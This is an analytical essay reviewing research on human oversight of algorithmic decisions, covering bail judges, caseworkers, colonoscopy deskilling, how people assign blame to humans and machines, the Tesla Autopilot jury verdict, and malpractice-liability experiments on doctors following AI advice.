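Deference can also be a rational response to incentives. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. Judges might therefore follow a recommendation without finding it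 persuasive, and learning more about the algorithm's error rate wouldn't necessarily change their decisions.

Operators also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. A caseworker who thinks young men tend to cheat may accept a flag on a young man's claim but look for reasons to dismiss the same flag on a pensioner's. This bias may not show in the overall share of system errors the caseworker catches. If the system makes the same number of errors in two groups of claimants, a caseworker who catches 60% of them in one group and 20% in the other has the same overall rate as one who catches 40% in both.

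An earlier study by Albright, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found something similar in Kentucky, where a bail reform set a default decision based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to override the default and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. Their discretion increased racial disparities in detention, so defendants who trusted judges to correct the algorithm's unfairness would have been relying on people who added to it.

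In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes some false overrides to people's need to contribute. A reviewer who approves 300 outputs in a row may start to wonder what the job is for, and may occasionally change one just to be doing something.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently failed to get many of the right answers from the model, or got them and didn't use them. GPT-4 is several generations old, but greater accuracy in newer models wouldn't solve this problem, because doctors could reject the additional correct answers too.

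Operators often don't learn how their decisions turned out, which makes it harder for them to improve. A judge who requires bail never learns whether it was necessary, which is the same problem that made the Dane County trial hard to analyse. Similarly, a caseworker who refuses an honest claimant's advance may hear nothing more unless the claimant complains.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a three-month study at a German university. Eight tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and their course's AI assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week. They disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating, but the tutors still didn't know whether they were making a difference. Eight tutors are too few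 to support general claims, and the setting was low-stakes. Still, boredom after three months is a bad sign for officials who might do such work for years.

### Whether skill fades

Even an operator who starts out as a good check may become a worse one. The World Economic Forum's argument that people stay competent through practice implies this decline, and the best-known evidence of it comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

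Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the cause was a loss of skill, roughly one in five patients whose adenomas doctors would previously have found went undiagnosed.

But the study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed, such as heavier workloads or a different mix of patients. In a later Norwegian trial, for example, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If ten in every hundred patients came from the second group instead of the first, the detection rate would fall by about four points even if the doctors' skill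 hadn't changed. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded.

Detection may also fall because doctors who are used to software checking the screen pay less attention when it is off, just as drivers used to a reversing camera may forget to look over their shoulder. Patients would suffer just as much as if the doctors had lost skill, but attention might recover faster.

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

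| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The figures show how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The software helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

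For the experienced doctors in this trial, the odds ratio for detection in the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval is compatible with a drop in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. That drop of five points would be nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported, though the two studies counted different growths. The phases also came in a fixed order, so improvement over time could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

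Early exposure might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software got better results when they later worked independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could account for much of the gap.

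Skill loss is therefore a real possibility, but nobody has established how large it is or how long it lasts. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes could check its own doctors for skill loss by turning the software off for a random sample of examinations each year and comparing the results. But some patients would then go without software that helps inexperienced doctors find polyps, so the hospital would have to consider whether it is fair to ask this of them.

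### When operators have information the system lacks

Operators are most useful when they have evidence that the system doesn't. At a child-welfare hotline, for example, staff decide whether a report of possible abuse needs investigation. Software gives them a risk score based on official records, but the person who answers the phone also hears what the caller says.

Lee and colleagues describe a study of such a hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which some of the displayed risk scores were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. This is close to a direct test of whether operators can tell good outputs from bad ones, and they did better than chance. The result doesn't by itself show that they met the break-even condition, which also depends on how often the scores were wrong.

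Lee and colleagues also summarise a study by Cheng and colleagues of hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Human discretion, which increased disparities in Kentucky, can therefore also reduce them, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate.

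University advisers seem to use outside information too. At Georgia State University, software identifies students who may need help. Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of advisers' interventions there plausibly drew on context the algorithm didn't have. A student's grades can show that something is wrong, but an adviser who talks to the student may learn that the cause is a sick parent or a second job.

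Humans and software can also work well together when both look at the same evidence. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

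These women had good reason to rely on radiologists who used AI. But the trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, or whether they overrode some of its correct results. It supports trust in radiologists and AI working together more than trust in the radiologist as a check on the software.

Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the bail judges who outperformed the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information it didn't have, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. Having extra information isn't enough, since every judge in a courtroom sees things that aren't in the data. A judge who gives too much weight to a defendant's nervous manner, for example, will do worse than one who ignores it.

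Defendants don't choose their judge and can't find out whether theirs is among the 10% who improve on the algorithm. A court that kept records of each judge's overrides and their outcomes could estimate this, at least for the defendants whom the judge released.

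## Whom people hold responsible, and in what sense

People affected by a decision often can't find out how well the operator checks the software. They might still want a person to decide, so that somebody has to give reasons, correct mistakes or take the blame. These are different demands, though people use the word "responsible" for all of them.

### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose a fraud model wrongly matches a claimant to a stranger of the same name who has £30,000 in savings. The developer wrote a careless rule for matching names. To meet a launch date, a manager at the agency skipped the final test, which would have exposed the rule. The caseworker, who had seven minutes for the file, saw the savings figure and stopped the payment. The claimant missed the rent and now owes the landlord a £60 late fee.

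Several parties caused the payment not to arrive. It would have arrived if the rule had been written carefully, the skipped test had been run, or the caseworker had not signed. The software was also a cause, in the sense that ice on a pavement can cause a fall.

Responsibility for a task exists before anything goes wrong. The caseworker was responsible for checking the file, and the manager for making sure the software worked. People usually assume that whoever is responsible for a task has the authority and skill to do it.

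Blame is moral condemnation for wrongdoing without a good excuse. The manager is probably the best candidate for blame here. The caseworker may have an excuse if nothing in the file contradicted the savings figure. A colleague who rang the claimant and discovered the mix-up would deserve praise.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify. Even a blameless caseworker owes the claimant an account of what was in the file and why it led to a refusal. But the caseworker can't explain why the software confused two people, so the agency or the developer has to explain that part.

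Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone or accept punishment. The agency is the obvious party to pay the £60. The law can make an organisation pay even if it did nothing morally wrong, as when employers pay for their employees' mistakes.

A claimant who says "the caseworker is responsible" could therefore be right about the task and the explanation but wrong about the blame and the £60. Survey researchers can't distinguish these meanings if they ask only who is responsible.

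### What people expect of bail software

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys that asked about different kinds of responsibility separately. Each survey had about 200 US residents and used real cases from Broward County, Florida, along with the scores that a risk tool called COMPAS had given the defendants. In one survey, a judge took bail advice from either an AI program or another human judge, and always followed it. In the other, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision alone.

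Each participant read eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human. They learned what the adviser or decision-maker had chosen and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. They then rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), such as "The AI program should justify their advice." The statements covered eight notions of responsibility, with blame and praise counted as one. The table shows how much higher participants rated humans than AI programs, and "n.s." marks differences that weren't statistically significant.

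| Notion | What the statement said about the human or AI | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has the authority to protect rights or prevent crime | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Power | Has the skills needed | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Task | Has this as its task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Obligation | Should ensure that it happens | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02 (n.s.) |
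| Cause | Led to the outcome | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Praise | Deserves praise for a good outcome | 0.13 (n.s.) | 0.46 |
| Blame | Deserves blame for a bad outcome | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |

Participants thought humans had more authority and skill than the AI program, and more of a duty to see the job done. They blamed the program about as readily as a human, and wanted an AI that decided alone to justify itself as much as a human would have to. However, they gave a human judge more credit for a good outcome than they gave an AI judge.

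Participants gave humans and AI similar ratings for blame, but for both, blame and liability received the lowest ratings and answerability the highest. Most participants wanted reasons from whoever advised or decided, and far fewer wanted that party to take the blame or pay.

Participants also seemed to treat answerability separately. Their ratings for task, authority, power and obligation tended to rise and fall together, as did their ratings for cause, blame, praise and liability, but answerability belonged to neither group. So people without training in philosophy also distinguish between owing an explanation and deserving blame.

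The low ratings for liability are harder to interpret. Lima and colleagues suggest that Americans may not expect compensation in such cases, since at least 21 states paid nothing to wrongly convicted people. The wording probably also lowered the ratings. Participants rated whether the judge or the program should compensate the victim, so someone who thought the state should pay would have disagreed in both cases.

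Neither survey asked about a judge who takes advice from software. In the survey about advisers, participants rated the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice. The results therefore show what people expect of software and of humans in the same job, but not how people divide responsibility between an operator and a system working on the same case.

### Explanations, unfairness and harm

If people want reasons, a system that gives them might attract less blame, or help people decide which human to blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested this in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, using three experiments with 1,153 participants. In the first, a technology firm's AI rejected a software developer for a job. In the other two, a hospital's AI decided that an emergency room patient with worrying symptoms was not an urgent case.

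The AI either gave no explanation, gave an ordinary one (Taylor lacked experience, or had no pre-existing conditions), or gave a discriminatory one (Taylor was a woman or, in some versions of the third experiment, African American). In the hospital scenarios, Taylor waited eight hours and then either saw a doctor and got medication or died. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and its deployer deserved.

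An ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much people blamed the developer, the deployer or the system. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developer, somewhat less for the deployer, and hardly at all for the system. When Taylor died, blame rose most for the hospital.

In the third experiment, the largest, the type of explanation had a medium effect on blame for the developer, with a partial eta-squared (eta-squared with the other factors set aside) of 0.07. The value was 0.01 for the hospital and zero for the system. For Taylor's death, the values were 0.08 for the hospital, 0.03 for the developer and 0.04 for the system. Harm therefore increased blame for the system a little, by about as much as for the developer, but unfairness did not change it.

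Lima and colleagues think people may blame each party for what it controls. Developers can determine which reasons a system uses, while a hospital decides whether to adopt it and what happens to patients as a result. If people do assign blame this way, an agency that starts explaining its fraud flags shouldn't expect claimants to blame it less. Their blame depends on whether the explanation reveals something unfair.

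Participants' comments suggest why blame for the system varied so little with what it did. Of 993 people whose comments the researchers could classify, 417 stressed the machine's part in the decision or said outright that it was to blame, while 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine. Those 174 gave the system almost no blame, whatever the reasons for its decision. A statistical model accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame for the system when it included the content of people's comments, compared with about 3% when it did not. However, participants wrote their comments after choosing a rating, so some were probably just justifying their choice.

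People who blame a machine may not mean that it did something morally wrong. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) observes that we can say a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes without thinking that the fire deserves punishment. This would explain why ratings for cause and blame went together in the bail surveys. Equal blame ratings for a judge and a program could therefore hide a difference, because participants might want the judge to feel guilty and the program's owner to fix the program.

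The 2023 experiments had no one in the caseworker's position. The software made each decision alone, and the "user" whom participants could blame was a whole firm or hospital. Some participants wrote that a human should have been reviewing the decisions.

### When the human and the machine both fail

A 2020 paper by Awad and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* concerns cars with two drivers, one who drives and one who monitors and can take over. In the first experiment, 786 US participants read about a car with two human drivers, two machine drivers, or one of each. In one scenario, both drivers made a mistake. The main driver was heading for a pedestrian, the supervising driver failed to intervene, and the pedestrian died.

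Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings didn't differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

| Main driver | Supervising driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of supervising driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
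| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Participants blamed the machine less when it shared control of the car with a human than when it shared control with another machine, even though it made the same mistake. Blame for the human did not clearly increase, since a human who supervised a machine got about the same rating as one who supervised another human (72.7 and 74.0).

Participants showed the machine no such leniency when it alone was at fault. In another scenario, the main driver was steering safely and the supervising driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants rated the responsibility of a machine that did this at 83.9 and that of a human at 86.9. Perceived ability doesn't explain the leniency either, because participants thought the human and machine drivers were about equally competent.

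In a second experiment, people in fully autonomous cars received a rating of about 33 after the car hit someone, although they had no part in driving it. Some participants evidently thought that choosing to ride in such a car made a person partly responsible. In a third experiment, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. There was no difference between humans and machines, so the discount may depend on there being a clear mistake.

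A caseworker who monitors software that automatically stops benefit payments is in a similar position to a person supervising a self-driving car. If the reduction in blame for supervised cars carries over, people would blame a benefits agency's software less for a wrongful stop when a caseworker was monitoring it. Awad and colleagues expect similar patterns outside driving but did not test for them. The two settings also differ, since a wrongly stopped payment is less vivid than a death and claimants may not know that software was involved.

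### A jury divides the fault

Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient on carmakers when a driver had also made a mistake. A Florida jury has since faced such a case. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending to look for his phone. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

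In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The judgment required Tesla to pay over $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee, who admitted he was wrong to be distracted by his phone, had settled separately.

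The verdict isn't final. The trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which has an entry from July 2026, lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to roughly $127 million.

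How does the jury's division compare with the experiment? Ratings of blame don't have to add up to 100, but shares of fault do. Turning the ratings for a machine driver and a human supervisor into shares gives a rough comparison:

human's share = 72.7 / (72.7 + 57.2) ≈ 56%

The jury gave the human a larger share than this, but it was very unlikely to have been trying to excuse Tesla. Jurors heard evidence about the company's conduct, whereas the experiment's participants read a few sentences about a car. One verdict isn't enough to tell whether juries favour carmakers, especially since Tesla had settled many similar cases before trial or had them dismissed.

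The case also shows that shares of fault don't determine who deserves punishment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a $200 million punishment for Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But suppose a shop knowingly sells a ladder with a cracked rung, and the buyer climbs it drunk and falls on a passer-by. The buyer might be mostly at fault for the injury, and the shop could still deserve punishment for selling it. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved.

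### The doctor behind the decision

Patients who discuss medical AI tend to want a particular person to be responsible. *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues, 2025) reports on three focus groups held in 2021 and 2022 with 18 German patients, who generally thought responsibility should stay with the person who has the last word. One said of a surgeon who gets suggestions from an AI, "whoever has the decision has the responsibility".

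Some of their reasons were practical. Patients can speak to their surgeon, but they may have no contact at the company that made the software. They also worried that they would have to prove the device had gone wrong, which a patient is in no position to do. One wanted the surgeon to be solely responsible so that patients wouldn't have to pursue the manufacturer for damages. This argument is about who is easiest to claim from, and it would be much weaker if hospitals paid patients first and then recovered the money from the manufacturer.

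Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, found a similar wish when they spoke to 16 patients and 11 physicians in Liège, Belgium. One patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Patients were also more willing to accept mistakes by doctors than mistakes by AI, and they stressed that a doctor is an identifiable person who can explain what happened.

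The physicians agreed that they were ultimately responsible, but they were uneasy about it because they don't control how the software is designed or how it works. One radiologist said it would be better if developers took responsibility, and that the software wasn't worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and answer for it.

Both studies were small and asked mostly about imagined tools. The German patients came from self-help groups, whose members may be more involved in their care than most patients. In Liège, the interviewers asked whether responsibility should lie with the doctor, the developer or both, which left out the hospital. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the way they asked about responsibility may partly explain why the answers centred on doctors.

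Larger surveys point to a disagreement between patients and doctors. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often assign liability to developers and institutions. Each group's answer suits its own interests, since patients want someone they can reach and doctors want to avoid lawsuits. The doctors' concern is consistent with the American Medical Association's survey, in which physicians ranked clear liability rules above six other regulatory measures.

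The two groups may disagree less than they appear to. A patient who says the doctor is responsible may mean that the doctor should explain the mistake, while a doctor who says the developer is liable may mean that the developer should pay for it, and both could be right. Dina and colleagues also mention a study in which physicians accepted personal moral responsibility but thought their institutions shared it. In their own planned experiment, they will ask about 300 Romanian adults to divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty. They will also explore whether people separate moral from legal responsibility, which would help to show how much of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means.

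### Wanting an answer and wanting someone to blame

The evidence that people want a human to be responsible for important decisions is strongest when responsibility means answerability. Participants in the bail surveys wanted an explanation more than anything else, and the patients in Liège and Germany wanted someone they could identify and talk to.

But the bail surveys also found that people wanted an explanation from software about as much as from a human, which seems to conflict with the patients' insistence on a doctor. The two groups probably meant different things by an explanation. The survey participants may have had in mind only a list of reasons, which software can produce. The patients also wanted someone who would listen to their reply. Similarly, a claimant who says "that isn't my savings account" needs a person who can look into it and change the decision.

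There is much less evidence that people want the operator blamed. Blame was among the lowest-rated notions in the bail surveys, and the patients in Liège were more forgiving of doctors than of AI. But participants in the driving experiments blamed humans heavily, and the Florida jury put two thirds of the fault on McGee. These results probably differ because the drivers had plainly made a mistake, whereas many of the bail decisions were reasonable guesses that turned out badly. People seem to want an explanation whether or not anyone did wrong, but they seem to blame the operator mainly when they can see an error.

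An explanation may be worth little if the person giving it has nothing to lose. If a caseworker could never face criticism or discipline, claimants might get polite letters and no corrections. This is a good reason to want operators who can be blamed for carelessness, but not to want them blamed for every bad outcome. A claimant can reasonably want the caseworker to face consequences for throwing away evidence and still not resent an honest mistake.

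Naming a human also doesn't guarantee that this person can answer questions about the decision. DWP's staff can tell a claimant why they refused a request but not why it reached them, because they don't know that a model referred it. Only the department can explain the referral.

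## Blame for following or rejecting the machine's advice

People seem to blame an operator mainly when they can see an error. A doctor using software can make an error by following advice that turns out to be wrong or by rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Most experiments on how people judge these errors ask participants to imagine a malpractice case, and malpractice law has its own standards for judging both.

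### Four cases under the law of negligence

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Breach depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done with the information available at the time, not on how the patient fared. For a doctor who receives advice from software, that gives four cases:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
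|---|---|---|
| **The doctor followed it** | No injury, so normally no claim, even if the doctor checked nothing | Breach if a careful doctor would have noticed the error |
| **The doctor rejected it** | Breach if a careful doctor would have accepted the advice or looked further | No injury, so normally no claim, even if the doctor was guessing |

Only the top-right and bottom-left cases are likely to reach a court. A doctor who never checks the software runs no legal risk as long as its advice is right, so the law does little to discourage the habit until someone is hurt. The experiments have the same limitation, since someone is harmed in every malpractice and court scenario.

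Trusting the software in good faith is not a defence in itself. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, an analysis of US law, physicians have a duty to apply the standard of care independently, whatever an algorithm's output. There is little case law on AI, but courts have generally been reluctant to excuse doctors on the grounds that a drug company gave inadequate warnings or a manufacturer made a mistake.

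Courts have traditionally based the standard of care on what doctors customarily do. Price, Gerke and Cohen inferred from this in a 2019 article that doctors take a legal risk whenever they depart from standard treatment. As HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization—or lack thereof* summarises it, the risk applies both to doctors who reject an AI's recommendation of standard care and to those who accept its recommendation of something else. If this inference is right, a doctor who wants to avoid legal risk should give the standard treatment and ignore the software whenever it recommends something else.

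Customary practice may be losing some of its legal force. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, defined reasonable care by what competent clinicians would do, and accepted that juries can sometimes find customary practice inadequate. But *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns that many courts will keep relying on customary practice for now. Real cases can't settle the matter yet. Sánchez mentions a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

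### A chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the prediction on potential jurors. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

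Standard care was not the only thing that mattered. When the software recommended 4,500 mg, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard 900 mg averaged 4.55, lower than the 5.09 average for doctors who accepted it.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor was negligent after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive. The researchers therefore recruited doctors from four university hospitals as the German counterparts of potential jurors and asked them to imagine being the expert in the case. They also surveyed German laypeople, to separate the effect of being a doctor from that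 of being German. After exclusions, the samples contained 1,202 US adults, 248 German doctors and 1,358 German adults.

| Advice and response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
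| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The table can be used to work out how much following the software was worth, by comparing doctors who gave the same dose. For the 2020 sample:

standard dose given: 5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22

nonstandard dose given: 5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22

Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor had followed the software. Participants therefore seem to have credited doctors both for giving standard care and for agreeing with the software, with agreement counting nearly twice as much. Tobia and colleagues call this the "follow both" model.

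In 2023 the same subtraction gives 0.42 points for following the software and 0.29 for the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues describe this as a successful replication. The pattern did hold, but the benefit of following the software was about a third of what it had been. Attitudes may have changed in three years, but the two studies also recruited through different panels, so the drop may have nothing to do with AI.

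All three groups in the newer study judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. German doctors rated a colleague who accepted such advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31, a significant difference. When the software recommended the nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting that advice were statistically equivalent in every group. The equivalence test was loose, because the researchers allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, around 0.7 or 0.8 points on this scale.

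Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German doctors also "follow both", but their data support only the effect of following the software. Averaged over the two doses, German doctors judged a doctor 0.50 points more favorably for following the software. They judged a doctor 0.22 points more favorably for giving the standard dose, a difference that chance could explain. The results fit just as well with experts who care only about whether the doctor followed the software. The sample of 248, smaller than the researchers had hoped for, was too small to decide between the two explanations. German laypeople leaned the other way, giving more weight to the standard dose.

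German doctors were also more lenient overall than US adults, by 0.67 points. In the 2023–24 samples, every average was above the scale's midpoint of 4, including those for doctors who had rejected standard-care advice. The typical participant thought a careful doctor could have made even these decisions.

In both studies, the hospital had the software. Neither included a doctor without AI for comparison, so they can't show whether having it makes a finding of negligence more or less likely.

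### A missed bleed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues included that comparison in a 2025 experiment with 1,334 US adults, published in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist being sued by a patient or the patient's family. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and signs of lung cancer in the other. Participants then answered one yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

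The radiologist's mistake was the same throughout. What varied was whether there was an AI system, whether it had caught the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who found against the radiologist in each version:

| The AI system | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
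| None | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Missed it too; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Caught it; 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Two of the comparisons involved people who were given no error rates for the AI. When the AI had caught the bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of them finding a breach was 17 points higher than with no AI, a statistically significant increase. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share was six points lower than with no AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

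Some of this penalty is fair, because a radiologist who has seen a flag knows more than one who hasn't, and a careful radiologist looks harder after seeing one. But the size of the penalty should depend on how accurate the flags are, and participants who didn't know the error rate had to guess. Bernstein suspects that they overestimated the AI's accuracy. People fall into thinking that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", he said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

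In the bleed case, disclosing the error rates reduced findings of breach against the radiologist from 72.9% to 48.8% when the software had caught the bleed, and from 50.0% to 34.0% when it hadn't. In the cancer case, the drops were six and seven percentage points. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had around 136 people, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

It isn't clear that a 50% false-alarm rate should excuse anyone. If half of the software's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a strong reason to look again before giving a drug that makes bleeding worse. Participants may have heard "50%" and concluded that the flag was worthless. Bernstein's team instead proposes that reminding people of the software's fallibility makes them more forgiving of human mistakes too. This fits the other result, in which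 a figure as low as 1% also helped the radiologist.

### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected the verdict. The study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reused the bleed case with 282 participants and software that had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it unaided, then again with the flag, and still saw no bleed. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found against the radiologist who read once and 74 of 140 (52.9%) against the one who read twice.

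Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading than after a double reading, but the counts give 41%. The gap is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist with no AI. Reading the scan unaided first seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the software.

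Reading twice did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants were rewarding evidence of care, which a negligence standard requires. In Schaffernak and colleagues' study, German eye patients similarly preferred doctors who made their own assessment before seeing a suggested diagnosis. Still, the two versions of the radiology case differed in both the number of readings and their order. A radiologist who read twice after seeing the flag might have been judged just as leniently, but nobody has tested this.

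Double reading takes longer, but according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues expect it to make radiologists more accurate by keeping the software's answer from influencing their first impression. That is plausible, but a radiologist who has already written "no bleed" may be reluctant to change that reading. The study does not establish whether double reading helps when the software misses the abnormality.

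### From one reader to a jury

Survey participants who read a one-page case and choose an answer are a poor model of a jury. Tobia and colleagues note that their participants heard no experts, whereas real jurors would normally hear experts argue for and against taking the software's advice. An expert could explain why a radiologist might reasonably dismiss a flag. Many participants also failed to follow even a short written case. Tacconelli and colleagues dropped almost half of their US respondents, mostly for not finishing or failing attention checks, and a court can't do that with jurors.

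Deliberation could make the effects larger. Suppose that 12 jurors are drawn at random from people like those in the double-reading study, and that whichever side has a majority at the start usually wins. The chance that at least seven begin on the patient's side is:

one reading (74.7% each): about 94%

two readings (52.9% each): about 47%

On these assumptions, a gap of 22 points between individuals becomes a gap of 47 points between juries. But discussion might shrink the effect if one juror asks how often the software raises false alarms and the others realise they had assumed it never did. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, though lawyers take into account what a jury would do when they settle.

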